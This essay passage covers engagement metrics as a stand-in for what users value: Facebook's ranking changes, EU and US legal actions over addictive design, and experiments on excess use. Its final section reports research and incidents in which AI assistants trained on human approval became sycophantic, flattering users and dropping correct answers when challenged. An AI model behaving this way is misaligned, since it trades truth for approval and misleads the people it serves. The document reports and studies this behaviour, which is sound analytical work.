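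Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented the April 2020 proposal to Zuckerberg. She wrote in her notes that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook held back the proposal, which might have reduced engagement. It later adopted a change that met this condition, setting the value of the angry reaction to zero. Engagement did not suffer, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the Post's report.

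Zuckerberg's condition shows how far the reform had moved from its purpose. Facebook had set out to improve well-being, which it couldn't measure every day. Research had linked well-being to exchanges between people, so the company scored those exchanges and had its teams raise the score. Publishers and political parties then learned what raised it, consistent with Goodhart's law. Two years later, a team that wanted to improve what people saw first had to show that its change would not materially lower this score, which Facebook had created for the same purpose.

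Facebook disputed much of the criticism. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization, so the company employs a team to limit the damage. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said Facebook had tested several versions of the system and done significant research before launch, according to a report carried by Canal Meio. Stone's point is fair, but the researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded anger. Backstrom partly agreed with them in 2021, when he said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

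Unlike the phone dashboards, Facebook's 2018 reform changed an optimization target. The company replaced one kind of logged activity with another, and it kept the new target even after survey results and its own researchers had cast doubt on it.

### Addictive design under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, which covers many of the tricks in Brignull's catalog. It also requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' health. In 2026 the European Commission used this requirement to challenge the design of the feed.

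The first finding concerned TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system. It said that by constantly "rewarding" people with new videos, TikTok puts them in "autopilot mode". The website that grew out of Brignull's catalog, now called Deceptive Patterns, includes the finding in its reading list, although an endless feed involves no hidden fee or misleading button.

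The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use in its own data, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. How often people open an app is close to sessions per user, which Bing had treated as a sign of satisfaction. Since frequent use can indicate either satisfaction or compulsion, it would have to be interpreted alongside other evidence, such as whether people use the app late at night.

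TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was reportedly hoping for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

On July 10, 2026, the Commission reached a similar view of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It found that the apps' time management tools, including those that Meta switches on for teenagers, were easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use. If that is right, tools of this kind, which phone makers and platforms had offered since 2018, were mostly ineffective. The Commission also doubted that parental controls work for parents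 without the time and skill to learn them, or that links to mental health advice on a separate page do much good.

It wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The last demand concerns the ranking target but doesn't specify what Meta should rank by instead. Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that much depends on the replacement.

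A third finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, followed on November 6. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) points out that Amnesty International had documented the same pattern in two studies. She also says TikTok led the industry away from people's real-world connections, the opposite of the direction Zuckerberg had announced in 2018. She wants binding design rules for all platforms, because case-by-case settlements could end in quick fixes.

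All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and describes the finding's purpose as largely strategic and symbolic.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American plaintiffs had to find a way around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In the first addiction case to reach a jury, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or KGM, therefore focused on design. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay lead people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally, and that the companies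 had been negligent in building them. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so their argument resembles the principle from Fogg's lab that designers are responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.

On March 25, 2026, after a five-week trial in which YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies a new trial in June and that they filed notices of appeal in July, with their full arguments to follow.

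Section 230 is likely to matter on appeal, since the companies' lawyers raised it throughout the trial. Design is hard to separate from content. Autoplay, for example, keeps a child watching only if the next video interests her, and somebody else made that video. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) warned against celebrating the result, even though the site accuses Meta of putting growth metrics before users' safety. The jurors decided only what had happened to one person, so their verdict can't settle how much harm social media does to teenagers in general.

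The award was small for companies of this size. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, or $6 million every 37 minutes. But thousands of people, school districts and local governments have filed similar suits, and a thousand awards like Kaley's would cost $6 billion. That gives the companies a reason to settle, and most of the test cases since then have ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two young plaintiffs either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on October 28. One of the two plaintiffs had just settled with Meta, and the other did so two days later. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, so the only remaining defendant was Snap, the maker of Snapchat.

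Two New Mexico cases are easy to confuse with these. One produced a verdict the day before Kaley's. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed that verdict as another defeat for companies that addict and harm children. In the other, a judge ordered Meta in October to pay a $25 billion penalty, but that case was about misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

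The largest change to the products came from state attorneys general, who accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began in federal court on August 18, according to the California Attorney General. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) gives the total as $17.1 billion. The agreement still needed court approval when the parties announced it.

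*Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (Zahn, Katersky and colleagues, 2026) describes a settlement under which users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. Meta will stop showing them how many likes a post has and will offer them a feed without personalization. Meta (2026) adds that it will block its apps at night by default and mute notifications during school hours. It called on TikTok and YouTube to do the same, saying the protections would only be truly effective if they did. That is probably true, since a teenager whose time on Instagram has run out can open another app. Matching limits would also keep Meta from losing that time to its rivals.

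A limit that a teenager can't dismiss is much stronger than the reminders the Commission had criticized. ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reported that critics still wanted stronger rules. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC called for action on the data practices behind the harm. Apart from the optional feed, these terms restrict when and for how long teenagers can use the apps, but do not change the ranking target. A 15-year-old who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram will never reach the limit, and unless she chooses the other feed, Meta can keep ranking what she sees by predicted engagement.

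## How far engagement departs from what users value

The European findings and the American lawsuits rest on the assumption that people use these apps more than is good for them, or more than they want to. The companies can reply that nobody has to open Instagram, and that a woman who opens it every evening, when she could read or phone a friend, presumably prefers it. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are evidence of what they want. Relying on choices leaves people to judge what is good for their own lives. It also avoids a weakness of surveys, in which people can describe the person they would like to be without having to act on it. If the reasoning holds, a company that raises engagement is giving people more of what they value.

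Engagement fails as a measure of what users value to the extent that people do things they would rather not do. Experiments can partly answer how often that happens, but a company's logs are not enough to settle the question.

### Two selves, one log

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains the difficulty with a mathematical model of a company that tries only to make its users happy. The company can observe how long users stay, but not how much they benefit.

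A user watches a stream of videos, and two selves share control of her. The impulsive self reacts first. If a video has hooked it, she goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account what the impulsive self is likely to do. Four quantities describe her situation:

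- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

A visit has two phases. At first she watches because she wants to. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each video is worth *v* − *W* more to her than the alternative. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. She gains nothing from these, and each one costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

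videos per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Here are four feeds for a user with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
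| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

In an A/B test against the original, the second and fourth feeds would each double the number of videos watched. The second would also double the value of a visit, while the fourth would reduce it to zero, and the company couldn't tell them apart by the length of the visits. If the company made the fourth feed any more moreish, the user would stop visiting, and her viewing would drop from ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

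Moreish videos can also be better videos. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.08 whenever *p* rises by 0.1. At *p* = 0.5, the user of the original feed now watches six videos and gets a net value of 6, both higher than before. At *p* = 0.75, she watches eight, but the value falls back to 5. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only up to *p* = 0.5.

More generally, the feed that maximizes engagement gives users nearly as much value as possible if no video is very moreish and all the videos are about equally valuable. The second condition matters even for someone with perfect self-control. The man with the dripping tap stays longer if his instructions come in three mediocre videos instead of one good one.

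The model also supports counting return visits, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a user's return shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing to her. The user of the third feed comes back as reliably as the user of the first, although she gets less than half as much value from it. Among many users, some have better alternatives than others, so a fall in value will drive a few away. Longer visits by fewer people are therefore a warning sign. If a friend's link brings a user into the app, the reflective self may not have made the decision to open it.

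All this assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real interests, which someone who enjoys wasting an evening might dispute. The model also leaves out habits and doesn't determine how large *p* is on any actual app.

### Time people would not have chosen

A 2020 experiment came close to measuring the second phase of the visit. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. These took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override them immediately.

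Participants who could limit their own app use were not paid to do so, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the group offered this feature used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 16 percent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with simple revealed preference, because a person who always does what she wants has no reason to pay for limits on her own phone use.

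The researchers separately offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, so habit is part of the explanation. People also predicted their own use fairly well, as the reflective self does in the two-selves model. The control group underestimated its use by about 4 percent.

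Allcott and colleagues then estimated that if people had no self-control problems, their use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. This long-run effect is larger than the effect of the limits because using the apps now builds a habit of using them later. The estimate depends on their model of habits and demand, although most of the other assumptions they tried produced a larger one. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The six apps also include web browsers, so some of the 48 minutes may have been spent shopping or reading the news.

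People can use a platform more than they would like to and still be much better off with it. Even if the estimate is right, people would have chosen in advance to spend about two-thirds of the time they spent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, put the total cost of the excess use to American users at about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform's benefits to its American users are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

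### What Twitter users said they wanted

Time limits concern how much people use an app, so they are little evidence of whether its ranking model picks posts people value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

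The table shows the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 moves a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and a difference of 0.75 moves it to the 77th.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
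| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24, and they lowered readers' opinion of their political opponents. Ranked tweets overall made people slightly happier as well as angrier.

Twitter's own long-running experiment found a much bigger difference in use: people with a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day, according to Cunningham and colleagues. So the ranking greatly increased use but added very little satisfaction per tweet, and it reduced satisfaction with political tweets. People who read more tweets and like each one slightly more may still get more from Twitter in total, but that argument is a weaker defense of how the ranking handles political tweets.

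Milli and colleagues also took the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and selected the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same. So what people say they want is not automatically good for public debate. Many tweets had tied, because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent, and when the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided.

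The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Twitter's ranking had also influenced which tweets appeared in the chronological timeline, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

### Feeds without engagement ranking

Removing engagement ranking can reduce the time people spend on a feed but also lower the quality of what they see. In 2020, as part of a research project with outside academics, Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The share probably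 rose because the normal ranking includes measures of quality as well as predicted engagement.

The new feeds had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Large changes to ranking have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found that the company's 2018 reform made no difference to their general well-being.

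Both sides can cite these results. People used the chronological feeds less, which suggests that they liked them less, yet spending a fifth less time on Facebook did not noticeably change their political attitudes. The experiments are a weak test of value because a chronological feed can have its own flaws, such as favoring whoever posts most often. Publishers and politicians also kept writing for the ranked feeds that everyone else had, so experiments on individual readers can't show what people would post if engagement ranking disappeared altogether.

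### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Other researchers had people stop using a product entirely, a design since applied to AI assistants. In an experiment that Allcott and three other economists published in 2020, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, about 20 times the size of the one described above. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 for staying off for only the first week, so everyone knew the study was about staying off the platform. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had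 felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

Six weeks without Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved emotional state by 0.27. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they tested. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected to a post on X that presented both effects as real improvements.

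These effects are small, but they don't vindicate the apps, because people who were getting a lot of happiness from Facebook should have felt worse without it. Most of the time people saved by quitting Facebook, and all of the time they saved by quitting Instagram, went to other apps on their phones, so the study mainly compares the two platforms with those apps. It also included only people willing to quit for $25 a week, so it probably missed those who valued the platforms most.

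### Products that people wish did not exist

A student may use Instagram for exactly as long as she intends and still wish that nobody had invented it. If all her friends use it, she misses out by quitting on her own. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would have to be paid, or would pay, to take different kinds of four-week break. The students knew that their answers could determine real payments.

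| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Users need $55 | Users need $47 |
| The user, while the researchers also ask the other participants to leave | Users need $39 | Users need $37 |
| All participants on campus, as valued by users | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus, as valued by users and nonusers | Students would pay $43 | Students would pay $9 |

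The first row is the usual measure of a product's worth to its users, and by that measure both apps are valuable, but the third row reverses the result. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that among users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, given as the main reason by 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. Only 5 percent of students wanted a world without Maps, which the study included for comparison because it has no social side.

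The result is stronger on some measures than others. Sixty percent of TikTok's users would have paid for a campus-wide break, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. A month off together may appeal to students who would not want to lose the app for good. On Instagram, only 46 percent of users put a negative value on having it on campus, so the $6 average reflects a minority who feel more strongly than the majority. Students are also unusually exposed to what their friends are doing, so the trap may be weaker for a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to sell furniture.

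Still, the experiment shows that revealed preference has a limit unrelated to willpower, because a choice shows only what someone prefers given what everyone else is doing. The estimates of benefits worth $50 billion or more are based on such choices, so they leave out any harm that one person's use does to others. Return rates also leave out this harm, since a student caught in such a trap has good reason to come back every day.

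### The case for return rates and surveys

For many other purposes, return visits and long-term use follow value more closely than clicks do, as the companies' defenders would expect. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer measures of quality, which mainly let in more clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years. YouTube found the same pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising.

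The defenders can also point out that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spend less time and return less often than those with ranked feeds. At least some of that difference probably reflects better recommendations.

Companies could also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues were already surveying users about individual posts or videos, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers, as YouTube did. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predictions of whether users would call them "worth your time," and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another Facebook analysis, using predictions of which posts people would dismiss raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3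 percent and cut inflammatory viral posts by 8 to 10 percent.

Surveys have problems too. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, accounting for roughly 4 percent of the variation. Wording also matters, since most people will agree that a post was worth their time. YouTube has therefore used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term return rates, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most recommender systems still optimize mainly for engagement.

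Another option is to let people state their wishes whenever they like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a film recommender that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as never to suggest war movies. A language model rates how well films fit various requests, and those ratings are used to train a smaller, faster model. The recommender then adds the smaller model's prediction as a term in its usual weighted score. In a trial with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement did not fall. The trial was tiny, and people choosing a film have usually thought more about what they want than people opening a feed have.

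Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, but this may be because they tend to keep default settings rather than because they are content. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Meta document from a court case that describes a setting for hiding the number of likes. When people had to switch it on, 0.72 percent did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Most people still preferred to see likes, but about a third accepted whichever setting they were given, so their choice revealed little about their preferences.

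### Which users the gap affects

The averages in these studies hide large differences between people. In the self-control experiment, 42 percent of participants did not want to change their phone use, while about 40 percent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. That 13 percent therefore accounts for over a quarter of the excess time. A company that looks at average satisfaction could overlook this group.

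The benefit of leaving a platform seems to vary with age and sex, and the pattern differs between Facebook and Instagram. In the large deactivation study, people over 35 gained most from leaving Facebook, and women under 25 gained most from leaving Instagram. Business Today (2026) reports an improvement of 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24, nearly three times the Instagram average. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results need confirmation.

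None of the experiments whose effect sizes are reported here included children, although teenagers are at the center of the lawsuits and the Meta settlement. The self-control results were similar for participants under 30, but the average age in that group was 24. The data on time use and deactivation also come from 2020, before short videos became a large part of Instagram and Facebook.

Engagement still partly reflects what the American adults in these studies value. They would have chosen most of their use in advance, and average effects on mood are small. But the best available estimate is that they would not have chosen about a third of that use, and the mismatch is clearest for a minority of heavy users, for political posts on Twitter, and for students who use an app mainly because their friends do. In each of these cases, a company that judged its product by time spent would have counted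 the unwanted use as success.

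## Helpfulness as a training target and the GPT-4o update, 2021 to 2025

Social media companies mostly inferred what people valued from what they clicked and watched. The companies that built AI assistants began by asking people which of two answers was better. These comparisons are closer to YouTube's star ratings than to its watch time, and they record people's stated judgments, which a log of clicks leaves out. They are still a proxy for helpfulness, because an answer can please the person who reads it without helping her. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

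### What "helpful" meant in 2021

The AI company Anthropic set out to build an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, "as concisely and efficiently as possible". It asks for details when it needs them, and ideally it redirects people who ask for the wrong thing. For example, it should suggest a better way to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is far too low-level for the job.

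This is close to the usability standard of 1998, which measures whether people reach their goals and how much time and effort that takes. A long answer to a short question would count against the assistant, as would an unnecessary follow-up question.

An appendix to the paper defines helpfulness more broadly, as always trying to act in people's "best interests". The two definitions can conflict. Writing a finished essay for a student who asks for one is helpful under the first definition, but comments on her own draft might serve her better. Askell and colleagues left open whether an assistant should be guided by people's preferences, the preferences they would have in some idealized form, or their well-being. They also wrote that whoever deploys an assistant has to take responsibility for how it defines such terms.

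Anthropic showed people two answers at a time and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one, so a single choice covered both qualities. It used the same interface to collect training data and to run A/B tests between models. Before training its scoring models on these choices, it trained them on public signs of approval, such as the popularity of answers on the question site Stack Exchange.

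### How comparisons become a score

OpenAI published the best-known early version of the full method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The models are long obsolete, but OpenAI described the same basic training sequence when it explained its ChatGPT updates in 2025. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict internet text, and trained it in three steps.

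1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model, which is a separate model that scores answers, learned to predict their choices.
3. The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely.

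A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so each one gives the reward model a lot to learn from. For any pair, the model turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is A's score minus B's score

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then *d* is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. A difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the contractor's actual choice. At 73 percent, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

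A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The model can therefore rank one useless answer above another without any sign that both are useless.

A program that maximizes the score will also exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is Goodhart's law again. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the assistant moved away from the model that had come out of the first step:

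training score = *r* − *β* × ln(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, *p* is the probability that the assistant now gives that answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that the first-step model would give it. The company chooses *β*. The larger it is, the less the assistant can move away from the first-step model to get a higher score.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. In these tests, training on people's approval made the assistant both better liked and more truthful.

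Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their main metric, the ratings of about 40 contractors. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and might misjudge what a user wanted, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about. Anthropic used a similar method that year, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) raised the concern that the method might make models aligned only "on the surface".

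### Early studies of sycophancy

Sycophancy was one way high ratings could mislead. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced by newer models.

| Test | What the researchers did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asked for comments on a poem, argument or math solution, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked it | Praised the work more if the user liked it and less if the user didn't |
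| Challenge | Answered the assistant with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often dropped correct answers; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions |
| Suggestion | Mentioned a wrong answer while saying the user was unsure | Lost up to 27 percent in accuracy (Llama 2); GPT-4 changed least |
| Wrong poet | Asked about a famous poem but named the wrong author | Often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the poet when asked directly |

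To test whether human judgments were part of the cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

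Training can magnify even an effect this small. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 56 percent of the time. A reward model that has learned this scores the agreeing answer 0.24 higher. Without the penalty, maximizing this score would make the assistant agree every time. With the penalty, if the first-step model agreed half the time, the optimal odds of agreeing are (56/44) raised to the power 1/*β*. The assistant then agrees 56 percent of the time when *β* is 1, matching the raters, and about 92 percent of the time when *β* is 0.1.

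Real training involves many features at once, and the results were more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues had the reward model behind Claude 2 choose the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy fell as the number of answers grew. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning (the third of InstructGPT's steps), sycophantic feedback and the tendency to repeat users' mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed to it.

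The researchers also compared answers to 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. But the workers were judging answers to somebody else's mistake, and people who held the belief themselves might have chosen the flattering answer more often.

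### Where newer studies place the cause

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of openly available models from five families, at each training stage the researchers could obtain, to find where sycophancy originates. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This supports the view that assistant training produces much of the problem. Human approval is unlikely to be the only cause, though, because later training includes imitating sample answers as well as learning from preferences, and the study found a second sycophantic behavior with a different origin.

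Sycophancy may also be several different problems. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the text of the answers identified the type 57.8 percent of the time, but the three types were perfectly distinguishable in the model's internal activity. A developer who tests for one type could therefore miss another, even if the answers look much the same.

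None of this research establishes how people perceive the answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and objected that researchers were not studying human perception. Fogg and Nass, by contrast, had asked their players how the computer's praise made them feel. A test that counts how often a model abandons its answer can't show whether users feel flattered or just find the assistant unreliable.

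### OpenAI starts counting users

ChatGPT began in late 2022 as a demonstration, and OpenAI had little experience running a consumer product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. OpenAI later bought the company.

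Turley said the decision was "controversial at the time". OpenAI's researchers had judged their work by whether a new system impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used it. A 1980s designer would probably have sided with Turley, since a product that people abandon is unlikely to be helping them. But by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, defended the measure, saying a return visit shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

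That reasoning is stronger for an assistant than for a feed, because most people bring their own questions to ChatGPT, as they do to a search engine. But a return visit doesn't show whether the last answer solved a problem or just made the user feel clever.

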